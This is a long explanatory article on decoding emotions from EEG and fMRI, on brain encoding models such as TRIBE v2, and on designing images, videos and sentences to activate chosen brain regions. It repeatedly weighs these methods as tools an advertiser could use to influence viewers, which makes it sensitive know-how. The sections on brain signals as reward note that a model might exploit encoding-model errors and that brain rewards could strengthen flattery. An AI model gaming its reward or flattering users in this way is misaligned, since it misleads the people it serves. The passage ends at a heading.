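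A decoder that only recognises which clip a person is watching would add little to a video service's ability to influence them, because the service already has a record of which clip is playing. Xu and Plataniotis found decoders recognising clips in several datasets, including FACED. This casts doubt on the most impressive result in Lu and colleagues' benchmark, also from FACED, where one model identified nine emotions in new people 48% of the time, against 11% by chance.

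Researchers can also inflate a score by saving many versions of a model during training and reporting whichever does best on the test data. *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (Suo, Wang and Li, 2026) found that choosing among 80 versions instead of five raised one model's score by 6.2 points on the trials used for choosing, with no gain on other trials from the same session. But when the training and test data came from different sessions, about half the gain on the SEED dataset carried over to other trials, so some of the improvement was real. The field has no agreed way to handle these choices. *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2025) reviewed 216 papers and found no common protocol.

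### Signatures of negative emotion and craving

With fMRI, researchers can look for a pattern across the whole brain. They train a model to predict people's ratings of a feeling, which gives every voxel a weight. For a new scan, the score is

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

where $x_i$ is the activity in voxel $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Neuroscientists call the set of weights a neural signature, and they can apply it to people who took no part in the training.

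One such signature tracks negative emotion. *A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments* used it to follow volunteers' distress as they waited for something unpleasant, without interrupting to ask how they felt. *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies* developed another signature from 59 people in more lifelike conditions, and it also worked in a separate group of 33.

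A signature of craving would be more obviously useful to someone selling alcohol or gambling. Koban, Wager and Kober trained one to predict how strongly people said they craved something on each trial. *The neurobiological cravings signature (NCS) as a predictive neuromarker of clinical outcomes* (Löfberg, Harp and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 39 patients with alcohol use disorder who looked at pictures of drinks in a scanner. The score accounted for 29% of the variation between patients in reported craving.

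The signature also gave some indication of who would relapse over the next three months. Of the 20 patients with the highest scores, 19 relapsed, compared with 11 of the other 19. When a patient who relapsed is paired with one who did not, the one who relapsed had the higher score about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the signature would have been a poor guide to individuals. At the cut-off the researchers judged best, it classified 27 of the 39 patients correctly, while predicting that everyone would relapse would have been right for 30. All of these figures are uncertain because only nine patients avoided relapse.

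### From a brain pattern back to a feeling

Inferring a mental state from brain activity is called reverse inference, and it often fails because the same activity accompanies many states. For example, the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, responds to frightening pictures, but also to pleasant ones and anything else that stands out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the amygdala is active in 80% of a viewer's fearful moments and 20% of all other moments, and that the viewer is afraid 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

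$$P(\text{fear} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.17$$

A service that treated every burst of amygdala activity as fear would be wrong five times out of six. If a better measure cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5%, the probability that a burst reflected fear would rise to about 46%.

Supporters of whole-brain signatures argue that these signatures provide this kind of improvement. The signature that tracked distress while volunteers waited, for example, responds to painful heat and pressure, unpleasant photographs and harsh sounds, but not to the strength of pleasant feelings. *The functional neurobiology of dispositions towards negative emotions* adds that such signatures work well in new samples and give fairly stable results when researchers repeat the test. That is a good reason to prefer them to single regions, but they may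 also respond to things other than the feeling they are named after.

The largest test so far gives mixed results. *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature* (Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 fMRI datasets from 2,175 participants, who viewed unpleasant pictures and sometimes tried to reinterpret them to feel less upset. In the four largest datasets, which included 730 people, brain networks that textbooks associate with controlling emotion were also active when people simply looked at the pictures.

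Sicorello and colleagues also tested a different signature of negative emotion on three of those four datasets, leaving out the one it was trained on. Its score was 0.69 standard deviations higher for unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones. But when people tried to calm themselves, the score rose by a further 0.15 instead of falling. An advertiser who saw the score rise could conclude that a clip had frightened the viewer when the viewer was trying to calm down.

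Scores are also hard to compare between people. Sicorello and colleagues found that people with a strong response in one brain region tend to have strong responses in nearly all regions. In one dataset of 33 people, the average correlation between regions was 0.58. A high fear score may therefore mean only that someone's brain gives a large fMRI signal in general. Comparing the same person's scores at different moments avoids this problem, but requires repeated scans.

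Lasting traits are harder to decode than passing states. Sicorello, Gianaros and colleagues studied 458 adults in *The functional neurobiology of negative affective traits* (2025). They could not predict neuroticism from brain activity, though they could decode a narrower trait, vulnerability to stress. With EEG, the top-ranked model in Lu and colleagues' benchmark correctly classified new people as more or less extraverted 54% of the time, against 50% by chance.

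### Headsets outside the laboratory

fMRI signatures need a scanner, so anyone who wants to monitor people in daily life has to fall back on EEG. Chiurco and colleagues note that companies already sell portable EEG devices directly to consumers, often without the consent procedures and professional supervision that patients get. Armed forces are interested too. Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*, reported that the US Air Force and Neurable, a consumer start-up, are studying whether headphones with built-in electrodes can track service members' cognitive fitness. The project costs $1.2 million, and its purpose is to find out whether the headphones can do this at all.

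The laboratory scores probably overstate what such devices can do. Most of the datasets above come from caps with 30 or more electrodes, while headphones and earbuds touch only a small part of the head. When Lu and colleagues blanked 60% to 80% of electrodes at random to simulate missing sensors, most models' scores fell close to chance. A model designed for a few electrodes might do better.

Movement makes the signal worse. Electrodes on the head also pick up signals from the jaw and forehead muscles and from eye movements, which can obscure the brain's. Laboratory volunteers sit still, and researchers filter out much of the remaining interference, but people wearing headphones walk, talk and chew. Some of this interference could help a decoder. Smiling tenses the face, so a headset might appear to read amusement from the brain when it is detecting a smile. An advertiser may not care about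 the difference, but a phone camera can detect a smile without a headset.

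## Models that predict brain responses, and what AI gains from brain data

Every decoder needs a brain recording of the person whose thoughts or feelings it infers, whereas an encoding model needs recordings only from volunteers. How useful the model is to a video service depends on how accurately it predicts brain responses, and on whether its predictions hold for a particular viewer or only for the average one.

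Brain recordings can also help train general AI models. Some researchers fine-tune speech models on these recordings to improve how well the models represent meaning, and others hope that brain data will make AI safer. If such training also made a model more persuasive, it could affect everyone who used the model.

### The standard encoding model

The features in an encoding model usually come from a neural network that already does something else well, such as recognising objects or predicting the next word. Researchers run a film or story through this network and save the activity of its internal units. The prediction for each voxel is a weighted sum of these features at several delays:

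$$\hat{y}_v(t) = \sum_{d}\sum_{j} w_{v,j,d}\; x_j(t-d)$$

Here $\hat{y}_v(t)$ is the predicted activity of voxel $v$ at time $t$, $x_j(t-d)$ is the value of feature $j$ $d$ seconds earlier, and $w_{v,j,d}$ is the weight of that feature at that delay. The sums run over all features and delays. *LITcoder* (2025), a paper on a software library for encoding models, explains that because each delay has its own weight, the regression can learn the timing of the blood response in each voxel instead of assuming a fixed one.

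The number of weights can be enormous. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) used about 78,000 features at delays of 2, 4 and 6 seconds, which comes to roughly 234,000 weights per voxel. Six hours of scanning at one image every two seconds yields only 10,800 images. An ordinary regression with that many weights could fit even the noise in the training data. Ridge regression reduces this risk by penalising large weights. It chooses the weights that minimise

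$$\sum_t \big(y_v(t)-\hat{y}_v(t)\big)^2 + \alpha \sum_{d}\sum_{j} w_{v,j,d}^2$$

where $y_v(t)$ is the measured activity and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_v = (\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X} + \alpha \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y}_v$$

The matrix $\mathbf{X}$ has one row per brain image and one column per delayed feature, $\mathbf{y}_v$ lists the voxel's measured activity, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. Researchers set $\alpha$ by trying a range of values and keeping the one that best predicts parts of the training data left out of the fit.

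The method is still in use. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) applied a version called banded ridge regression, which gives each group of features its own penalty. The groups covered a film's social content, its visual content and written descriptions of the film. Separate penalties make a large group of visual features less likely to crowd out a small group of social ones.

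To score the model on held-out recordings, researchers compute the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured activity for each voxel, then average across voxels. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The score doesn't depend on scale, so a model that predicts every response at half its true size still scores 1. Many researchers also divide the correlation by the noise ceiling.

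### Inside TRIBE v2

Meta's TRIBE v2, the best-known recent encoding model, replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that learns from many people at once. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 7 May 2026) describes the model.

Three existing AI models process the stimulus. V-JEPA 2 takes in the last four seconds of video, Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 processes the sound, and Llama 3.2 reads each spoken word along with the 1,024 words before it. All three are frozen, meaning training on brain data doesn't change their weights. Twice a second, TRIBE v2 condenses the output of each model to 384 numbers and joins the three lists.

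A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, then combines these lists over windows of 100 seconds, so the predicted response to a scene can depend on something that happened a minute earlier. An output layer, different for each person in the training data, converts the result into predicted activity at 20,484 points on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. A similar model predicts activity in 8,802 voxels in deeper regions. The researchers shifted the recordings by five seconds to allow for the delay in the blood response.

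During training, they also blanked out each input 30% of the time, so that the model would still work when an input was missing, as in a silent film or a podcast. In a tenth of cases, they replaced the person's own output layer with a shared one for "unseen" people. A video service would use this shared layer, because it predicts a typical response without a scan of the viewer.

The datasets contain 1,117.7 hours of fMRI from 720 people. The paper's breakdown shows that only 25 of them provided the training data, and the other 695 were for testing. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts* incorrectly reported that Meta trained the model on all 720.

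| Dataset | Use | People | Hours of fMRI | Stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | Training | 4 | 268.7 | *Friends* and four films |
| BoldMoments | Training | 10 | 61.9 | Three-second clips |
| Lebel2023 | Training | 8 | 85.8 | Spoken stories |
| Wen2017 | Training | 3 | 35.2 | Silent clips |
| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | Testing | 86 | 160.6 | Full-length films |
| Le Petit Prince | Testing | 112 | 180.2 | Audiobook |
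| Narratives | Testing | 321 | 146.6 | Spoken stories |
| Human Connectome Project | Testing | 176 | 178.7 | Film, 7-tesla scanner |

Four of the 25 volunteers provided almost 60% of the training hours, mostly while watching one American sitcom. Long recordings of a few people give better training data than short recordings of many, but 25 people cannot represent the range of people who use a video app.

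Slow drift in the recordings was a problem here, as it is with EEG. D'Ascoli and colleagues found that a model with such a long time window could use the drift to score higher in brain areas that are otherwise hard to predict. They removed the drift, which made the scores lower but more trustworthy.

### What a correlation of 0.4 means

To test the model on new people, d'Ascoli and colleagues compared its prediction with the average brain response of everyone who had watched or heard the same thing. In the Human Connectome Project data, the correlation was close to 0.4. The model's prediction matched the group average about twice as well as the median person's recording matched the average of the rest of the group.

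Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it accounts for. Since 0.4² is 0.16, the model explains 16% of the variance in the average response, leaving 84% unexplained. Its typical error is $\sqrt{0.84}$, or about 0.92, times the error from predicting the average level of activity at every moment, which is an improvement of only 8%.

A single scan of one person is very noisy, so a model can beat most individual scans without being very accurate. If the median person's recording correlates with the group average at about 0.2, the two share only 4% of their variance.

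Even so, a weak prediction can help someone who only needs to pick from many options. Suppose that a service ranks a thousand clips, that predicted and real responses both follow a bell curve, and that they correlate at 0.4. The top clip's predicted response will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Its real response will average 0.4 × 3.2, or about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than roughly 90% of the clips. d'Ascoli and colleagues measured only how well the model follows activity from one moment of a film to the next, and this calculation assumes that it ranks whole clips equally well.

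Scoring that many clips would take little computing power. In Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026), *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, TRIBE v2 took about an hour to process 120 three-second videos on one graphics card of a type released in 2017. At that rate, a thousand would take a little over eight hours.

The regions that would interest an advertiser most are among the hardest to predict. Scores below the cortex were about a half to a third of those in the cortex, so the share of variance explained was roughly four to nine times smaller. These regions include the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens, which neuroscientists associate with reward. Most of the scores there were still above chance, but they may not reflect the activity of neurons. One of the eight regions counted as subcortical is the lateral ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities, yet text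 and sound helped predict the signal in parts of them. Blood flow in neighbouring tissue or movement of the fluid could explain that.

### The average person and one person

A model can predict the average response well and still say little about any one viewer. Averaging cancels the noise in individual scans, but it also cancels real differences between people. If a model captures only what people share, its correlation with one person's recording is roughly

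$$r_{\text{person}} \approx r_{\text{model, average}} \times r_{\text{average, person}}$$

For the median person in the 7-tesla data, this gives 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, or less than 1% of the variance. The figure is a rough guide, because it varies across the brain and should be higher in visual and auditory areas, where people respond more alike. Some of the unexplained variance comes from scanner noise and head movement. The rest is individual variation, which a service that relied on the average would fail to predict.

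The variation is greatest in areas that deal with meaning. Moussa and Toneva (2026), in *RABBiT*, found that early auditory regions respond similarly in different listeners, while higher-level language regions vary considerably. RABBiT is an encoding model for speech, and it handles this variation by splitting its prediction for each region into two parts:

$$\hat{y}^{(s)} = \text{shared response} + \text{correction for person } s$$

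For a new person, RABBiT keeps the shared part and learns only the correction, so it adjusts about 115,000 numbers, compared with around 200 million for ridge regression. With five minutes of scanning, its predictions were better than those of the shared part alone. It also beat ridge regression at every amount of data tested, from 5 to 40 minutes. The largest gains came in the language regions that vary most.

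TRIBE v2 can also be adapted to an individual. D'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned it on half of each test participant's recordings, at most an hour, and it then scored two to four times higher than a linear model trained from scratch on each person. Hung, Vu and colleagues (2026) report in *StimFlow* that their model for photographs reaches more than half of its full performance on a new person after one hour of scans.

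These advantages are largest when data are scarce. With about 9,000 training photographs per person, StimFlow's predictions had a correlation of 0.371 with activity in the visual cortex (14% of the variance), compared with 0.334 (11%) for ordinary linear regression. Hung and colleagues also built StimFlow to generate a range of possible responses to each photograph, because a person's brain responds differently each time they see the same one.

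Personalising an encoding model therefore now takes minutes in a scanner rather than many hours, but few people would have a brain scan to improve their video recommendations.

### How accuracy grows with data

TRIBE v2's accuracy rose steadily as d'Ascoli and colleagues added training data from *Friends* and the films, and showed no sign of levelling off. The relationship was log-linear:

$$\text{score} \approx a + b \log(\text{hours per person})$$

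where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each doubling of the data adds the same amount to the score, so going from 40 to 80 hours helps as much as going from 10 to 20 but costs four times as much. The four people in this dataset had already spent about 67 hours each in the scanner. At the estimated price of $935 an hour for a 3-tesla scanner, doubling that would cost about $63,000 per person.

In *TRIBE*, the earlier version of the model, accuracy also kept rising as the language model received more of the preceding dialogue, up to 1,024 words. Removing the transformer cut the average correlation from 0.31 to 0.23, while training on each person separately cut it only to 0.29. Most of the gain over simpler designs thus came from combining information over time.

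More data doesn't always improve predictions of brain responses. Moussa and Toneva trained RABBiT on brain recordings from six people watching *Friends*, and adding recordings of people listening to stories didn't consistently improve it. Using a larger speech model didn't significantly improve it either. RABBiT predicted responses to spoken stories better than TRIBE v2 in auditory and temporal language regions, despite being about 80 times smaller. The two did about equally well in frontal language regions, and TRIBE v2 did better in one area near the back of the brain's midline. The comparison covers only speech, while TRIBE v2 also handles video.

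### Unfamiliar stimuli and viewers with goals

A video service would want to predict brain responses to clips very unlike a sitcom, but the first TRIBE model was less accurate on such material. TRIBE won the Algonauts 2025 competition, in which 263 teams predicted four people's brain responses to films. Its average correlation with the measured responses was 0.32 for a new season of *Friends*, 0.26 for *Pulp Fiction*, 0.19 for the nature documentary *Planet Earth*, and 0.17 for a silent Charlie Chaplin film. The model had been trained on recordings from the same four people, so all of the decline comes from the change of film.

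The *TRIBE* paper also reports a normalised correlation of 0.54 and describes this as capturing 54% of the explainable variance. But a correlation has to be squared to give a share of variance, so the correct figure is about 29%.

TRIBE v2 has passed some tests on more artificial stimuli. When d'Ascoli and colleagues gave it pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters, it predicted activity in the regions known to specialise in each. It also predicted stronger activity in the left hemisphere for sentences than for lists of words, as in human recordings.

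Nasirzadeh Orang and While independently tested TRIBE v2 on charts from an earlier fMRI study, in which people had read two kinds of chart. They checked whether the model predicted which kind produced the stronger response in each of 14 cortical areas. It was correct in 11. If each prediction were an independent coin flip, the model would do at least that well about 3% of the time, but neighbouring brain areas are not independent. The agreement was mostly in areas that process vision, and several of the predicted differences were close to zero.

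The human participants had been answering questions about the charts, whereas TRIBE v2 received only the pictures. The model has no straightforward way to represent a task, and d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that it treats the brain as a passive observer. The same advert could have quite different effects on someone looking for a recipe, someone avoiding work and someone trying not to spend money, but TRIBE v2 would predict the same response for all three.

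In *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), language models wrote headlines that varied in emotional tone and in the attitude they expressed. Text-to-speech software read the headlines aloud, and TRIBE v2 predicted the brain's response. Because the responses were simulated, the study cannot show how the headlines would affect a reader. But a similar setup could generate and score stimuli automatically, which is the starting point for designing stimuli that activate chosen brain regions.

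### Brain-tuning

TRIBE v2 leaves the AI models that supply its features unchanged, whereas brain-tuning changes the internal weights of a pretrained model. Researchers attach an output layer that predicts fMRI activity, play the model the same stories that volunteers heard in the scanner, and adjust the weights to reduce the prediction error. They can then test whether the model has improved at anything else.

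In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) fine-tuned three speech models on 6.4 hours of brain recordings from each of eight people. Speech models tend to rely on how words sound, so "divine" may be closer to "divide" than to "god" in their internal representations. Brain-tuning shifted the later layers towards meaning. It also raised the match with the brain's language regions by 30% in two of the models, but not significantly in the third, Whisper.

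The researchers then tested the models on six tasks, including recognising speech, identifying words and classifying types of sentence. Brain-tuning improved all three models on five of them. On the sixth, recognising emotion in a voice, one model got slightly better and the other two slightly worse.

A control experiment suggests that the benefit came from the brain data. It disappeared when Moussa and colleagues shuffled blocks of the recordings so that they no longer matched the stories. Extra training on the stories' audio alone did little. The brain data added less than 0.7% to the models' original training data.

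The advantage was larger when Moussa and Toneva (2025) pooled several people's recordings. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, they trained one model on recordings from three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories. For new people, it needed only a fifth as much fMRI data to match the original model's best prediction of brain activity. With the full amount, its predictions were up to 50% better.

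In the same study, the researchers tuned a second copy of the speech model on the internal representations of Llama 2, a text language model, instead of on brain recordings. On the two language tasks they tested, the brain-tuned model matched this copy when given enough data but did not surpass it. A developer who wants a better speech model could therefore get the same improvement from a free language model, without collecting brain recordings.

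Brain-tuning has a clearer advantage for predicting brain responses. Tuning on Llama 2 did not produce the same steady improvement in matching brain activity. In RABBiT, removing brain-tuning reduced prediction accuracy for new people to about 60% of its level with brain-tuning. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) found that fine-tuned language models predicted fMRI better than the originals at every amount of training data, and improved faster as the data grew. It also found that tuning on fMRI improved predictions of recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, which capture much faster activity. Better encoding models are useful to neuroscientists, and would be just as useful to anyone who wanted to design stimuli with them.

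*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) cites work from 2020 by Joel Dapello and colleagues, who placed a simulated primary visual cortex at the front of an image-recognition network. The network then coped better with altered images. This approach used knowledge of how the visual cortex works, rather than training the network on brain recordings.

### Brain signals as a reward

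Chatbot developers often use people's ratings as a reward in training, so the model learns to produce answers people prefer. A brain signal could serve as the reward instead, without anyone having to give a rating. Most experiments so far use the error-related potential, an involuntary EEG response to seeing a mistake.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), the learner was a simulated robot arm. A decoder used EEG to estimate the probability that a human observer would regard the arm's current movement as a mistake. The researchers turned this estimate into a reward and added it to the ordinary reward for completing the task:

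$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{brain}}$$

This $\alpha$ is the weight given to the brain signal, and has nothing to do with the penalty in ridge regression.

| Weight on the brain signal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22 ± 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 |

At the best setting, the arm succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 22% with no brain signal. At the highest weight, it did worse than with no brain signal, perhaps because the decoder's errors began to outweigh the real task. The results also vary widely, and the 15-point gap between the best setting and no brain signal is less than half the reported spread in either condition.

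Older systems reduced the EEG signal to a yes-or-no value, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025). Many also needed calibration for each user, which makes them hard to scale. To avoid continuous recording, *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) trained a model to predict the EEG response from images of a driving scene, then used that prediction as part of the reward for a self-driving system. This encoding model stands in for a person and can provide a reward millions of times without further recordings.

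Someone could in principle train a chatbot or video generator the same way, using predicted activity in a reward region instead of the error signal. The driving system learns to avoid scenes that people find alarming, but this model would learn to produce whatever raised the predicted response. It might also learn to exploit the encoding model's mistakes, producing output that scores highly but doesn't have the predicted effect on a real brain.

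A brain signal can guide an AI system's output without being used to train the system. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) decoded whether ten people were satisfied with AI-generated images, with 81% accuracy. When the EEG suggested that someone was dissatisfied, their system rewrote the prompt and generated another image. The image generator's weights stayed the same, so it learned nothing that would carry over to the next user.

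### Proposals for safer AI

Some researchers want to use brain data to correct weaknesses in current AI. Donoso (2026) argues in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that everything people write or do originates in brain activity, and that ordinary training data therefore captures only part of human thought. If so, recordings might contain information about values or reasoning that ratings and text leave out. Donoso proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain", which would use neural signals to guide a model's preferences, and a related method that would use them to guide its step-by-step reasoning.

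Donoso's argument shows that brain activity contains more information than behaviour, but not that a scanner can recover the extra information. One encoding model explains 16% of the average response, which gives some idea of how much current recordings miss. Donoso, who runs a neurotechnology company, reports no experiment and suggests using scarce brain data at the training steps where it would help most.

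Training AI on brain data also poses a safety problem. People's ratings already reward flattery to some extent, because people like to hear that they are right. A signal from the brain's valuation system might reward it even more, since it would register how pleasant an answer felt before the person had considered whether it was true. Brain data might therefore align a model more closely with people's immediate reactions and less with their considered judgement.

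Mineault and colleagues' *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) is more cautious. It proposes fine-tuning AI systems on brain data and using neural recordings and behaviour to infer the goals the brain pursues. The aim is to improve safety without greatly increasing capabilities. But the paper concludes that some of the most promising approaches are infeasible today because researchers lack the data and tools.

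AI can also be the target of manipulation. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) measured how well ridge regression could predict fMRI responses from the features of different vision-language models, which process both images and text. It reports that models whose features better predicted responses in the early visual cortex were also better at resisting attempts to manipulate them into agreeing with a user. The study compared existing models, so some other difference between them could explain the pattern, and training a model to resemble the visual cortex might not make it harder to fool.

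### Persuasion after training on brain data

None of these experiments measured whether brain data made an AI model more persuasive, and no published study appears to have done so. The closest evidence is the emotion-recognition task in Moussa and colleagues' study, where brain-tuning did not consistently improve results. Recognising an emotion is a different skill from changing someone's mind. Most of the brain-tuned models were small speech models of about 90 million parameters, which convert sound into numerical features and cannot hold a conversation.

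Researchers could test the idea fairly simply by fine-tuning one copy of a chatbot on brain recordings and another on the same amount of ordinary data, such as people's ratings of the same stories. They would then have each copy discuss a political or commercial question with randomly assigned volunteers, and measure the volunteers' opinions before and after. Comparing the two copies would show whether any gain in persuasiveness came from the brain data itself.

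## Designing images, videos and sentences to drive chosen brain regions

Neuroscientists developed stimulus optimisation to learn what each brain area responds to. The method searches for a stimulus that an encoding model predicts will strongly activate a chosen area. Researchers who choose test images by hand may miss features they did not think of. A video service could use the same method for its own purposes if real brains respond as the model predicts.

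If $V_r$ is the set of voxels in region $r$, and $\hat{y}_v(x)$ is the predicted response of voxel $v$ to stimulus $x$, the score is the average prediction across the region, and the search looks for the stimulus $x^*$ that maximises it:

$$S_r(x) = \frac{1}{|V_r|}\sum_{v \in V_r}\hat{y}_v(x), \qquad x^* = \arg\max_x S_r(x)$$

Researchers can search for stimuli that suppress the region by negating the score. They can also target several regions at once. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) searched for images that would activate a face area while suppressing an area that responds to places, and the search produced faces against plain backgrounds.

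The simplest search scores a large collection of existing photographs or sentences and keeps the best. The alternatives create something new.

### Three ways to create a stimulus

Gradient ascent starts from a blank or random image and improves it in small steps. Because an encoding model for images is usually a differentiable function, software can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the score. It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that helps:

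$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\nabla_x S_r(x_k)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart ran 2,500 such steps, starting from a plain grey image. They randomly shifted and rotated the image slightly at each step, which discourages patterns that work only at one exact position. They also subtracted the average preferences of all five target regions from those of the region they were aiming at. Without this subtraction, an image might score well just because every visual area responds to it. The resulting images contain eyes, mouths or receding streets, but do not look like photographs.

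A diffusion model can make the images more realistic. It starts from random noise and removes a little at a time until a picture remains. Luo, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration*, introduced a method called BrainDiVE that steers this process with an encoding model. At each step $t$, the diffusion model estimates the noise $\epsilon$ in the current image $x_t$. Guidance of this kind adjusts the estimate:

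$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon - \gamma\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\nabla_{x_t} S_r(\hat{x}_0)$$

In this formula, $\hat{x}_0$ is the current estimate of the finished picture, $\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}$ is the noise level at step $t$, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the encoding model influences the picture. If $\gamma$ is zero, the diffusion model produces the same picture it would without the encoding model.

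A related method edits an existing photograph, which is closer to what an advertiser would want. *BrainACTIV* (García Cerdas, Sartzetaki and colleagues, 2025) converted a photograph into an embedding and moved the embedding in the direction that the encoding model associates with a strong response. A diffusion model then redrew the photograph from the new embedding, keeping much of its layout. On a standard measure of visual difference, the edited versions were about twice as close to the original as random images were. Two encoding models not used in the editing also predicted the intended changes in brain response, but García Cerdas and colleagues did not test the images in a scanner.

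Evolutionary search needs no gradients. It treats the image or video generator as a black box and breeds better prompts. Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026), in *NEvo*, used it to design two-second videos, a format in which they found that BrainDiVE's approach failed. Each prompt is a row of slots for properties such as subject, lighting, mood and camera movement, and each slot takes one option from a fixed menu. The search works as follows:

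1. It fills the slots at random to make 20 prompts.
2. A generator turns each prompt into an image or video.
3. An encoding model predicts the response to each one, and the average across the target region is its score.
4. The search keeps the top 30%, or six prompts, as parents.
5. It makes new prompts by swapping runs of slots between pairs of parents half the time, then redrawing each slot at random with a probability of 20%.
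6. It returns to step 2 with the parents and their offspring.

Videos are slow to generate, so NEvo first uses 400 evaluations to search for the best still image. It then fixes that image as the opening frame and uses another 200 to search for the best motion. For an area that responds to faces, it might select a close-up of a face and then test different expressions and movements.

The finished videos scored higher, on average, than 99.8% of clips from a large collection of real videos. They also scored higher than about 96% of the clips researchers normally use to locate these brain areas. But the encoding model that guided the search also produced all of these scores. Nobody watched the videos in a scanner, and Tang, Salehi and colleagues say such a test is necessary.

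### Sentences for the language network

The clearest demonstration with text is an older paper, *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024). Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a scanner. The researchers used ridge regression on features from GPT2-XL, an early language model, to predict the average response of the left-hemisphere language network. The areas in this network respond strongly to language and much less to other things. On sentences left out of the training, predicted and measured responses correlated at 0.38, with a noise ceiling of 0.56.

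Tuckute and colleagues then used the encoding model to score about 1.8 million sentences from books, websites and other collections. They kept the 250 with the highest predicted response ("drive" sentences) and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences). A typical drive sentence was "Turin loves me not, nor will." A typical suppress sentence was "We were sitting on the couch."

New volunteers read these sentences in two experiments. One mixed the drive and suppress sentences with the original 1,000, and the other grouped sentences of the same kind into blocks.

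| Presentation | New people | Drive, compared with ordinary sentences | Suppress, compared with ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed together | 3 | 85.7% higher | 97.5% lower |
| In blocks | 4 | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |

Both experiments moved the response in the predicted direction in people whose data had not been used to build the model, but the increase was more than six times larger in one than in the other. The 85.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to the effect the same sentences would have in other settings, such as a page of advertising copy.

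Tuckute and colleagues also used gradients to turn random sentences into new ones. In two people, the sentences altered to raise the response increased it by 57%, but those altered to suppress it failed to do so. The search often produced something like a list of unconnected words, a kind of text the encoding model had not been trained on.

A strong response in the language network may mean that a sentence is hard to process, but it does not mean that the sentence is convincing. Among the 1,000 ordinary sentences, the response tended to be higher for those to which GPT2-XL assigned a lower probability (the correlation between surprise and response was 0.30). Many copywriters would prefer the sentences that reduce the network's response, because they are plain and easy to picture.

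### Images in the scanner

Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Modulating human brain responses via optimal natural image selection*, ran an early test of designed images on people. They predicted brain responses by averaging the outputs of eight encoding models, each trained on one volunteer's responses to thousands of photographs. They targeted three visual areas that respond most to faces, bodies and written words. For each area, they chose the 40 photographs with the highest predicted response from a pool of 72,000 and generated 40 artificial images to produce a high response. Six new people then viewed these images, along with others predicted to produce an average response.

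The high-scoring images produced stronger responses than the average ones in all three areas. But the artificial images did no better than the photographs in the face and body areas, and did worse in the word area. They did worse there because of the image generator rather than the encoding model. Gu and colleagues' generator could not produce readable text, so it drew things like bottles and speedometers with illegible markings, while the photographs included road signs.

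Shinkle and Lescroart used gradient ascent to make images for five brain regions, then scanned two people as they viewed them. In both people, four of the five regions responded more strongly to their own images than to images made for the other regions. But the difference was statistically significant in only three regions for one person and only in the face area for the other. Shinkle and Lescroart then designed images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. Those images produced significantly stronger responses in three of the five target regions, so the preferences they relied on were not unique to one person.

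The strongest evidence comes from *Diffusion-based stimulus optimization reveals functional organization across higher visual cortex* (Henderson, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made images with BrainDiVE and showed them to 12 new people. The images activated the intended areas and produced significantly greater category selectivity than natural images did. Selectivity is how much more an area responds to its preferred category than to others, so it can increase without a higher peak response.

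Henderson and colleagues also used images to separate the activity of two face-responsive areas, the occipital face area and the fusiform face area. Some images activated the first more strongly, and others the second. Randomly chosen photographs of faces would not achieve this, because most faces activate both areas.

### Personalised images

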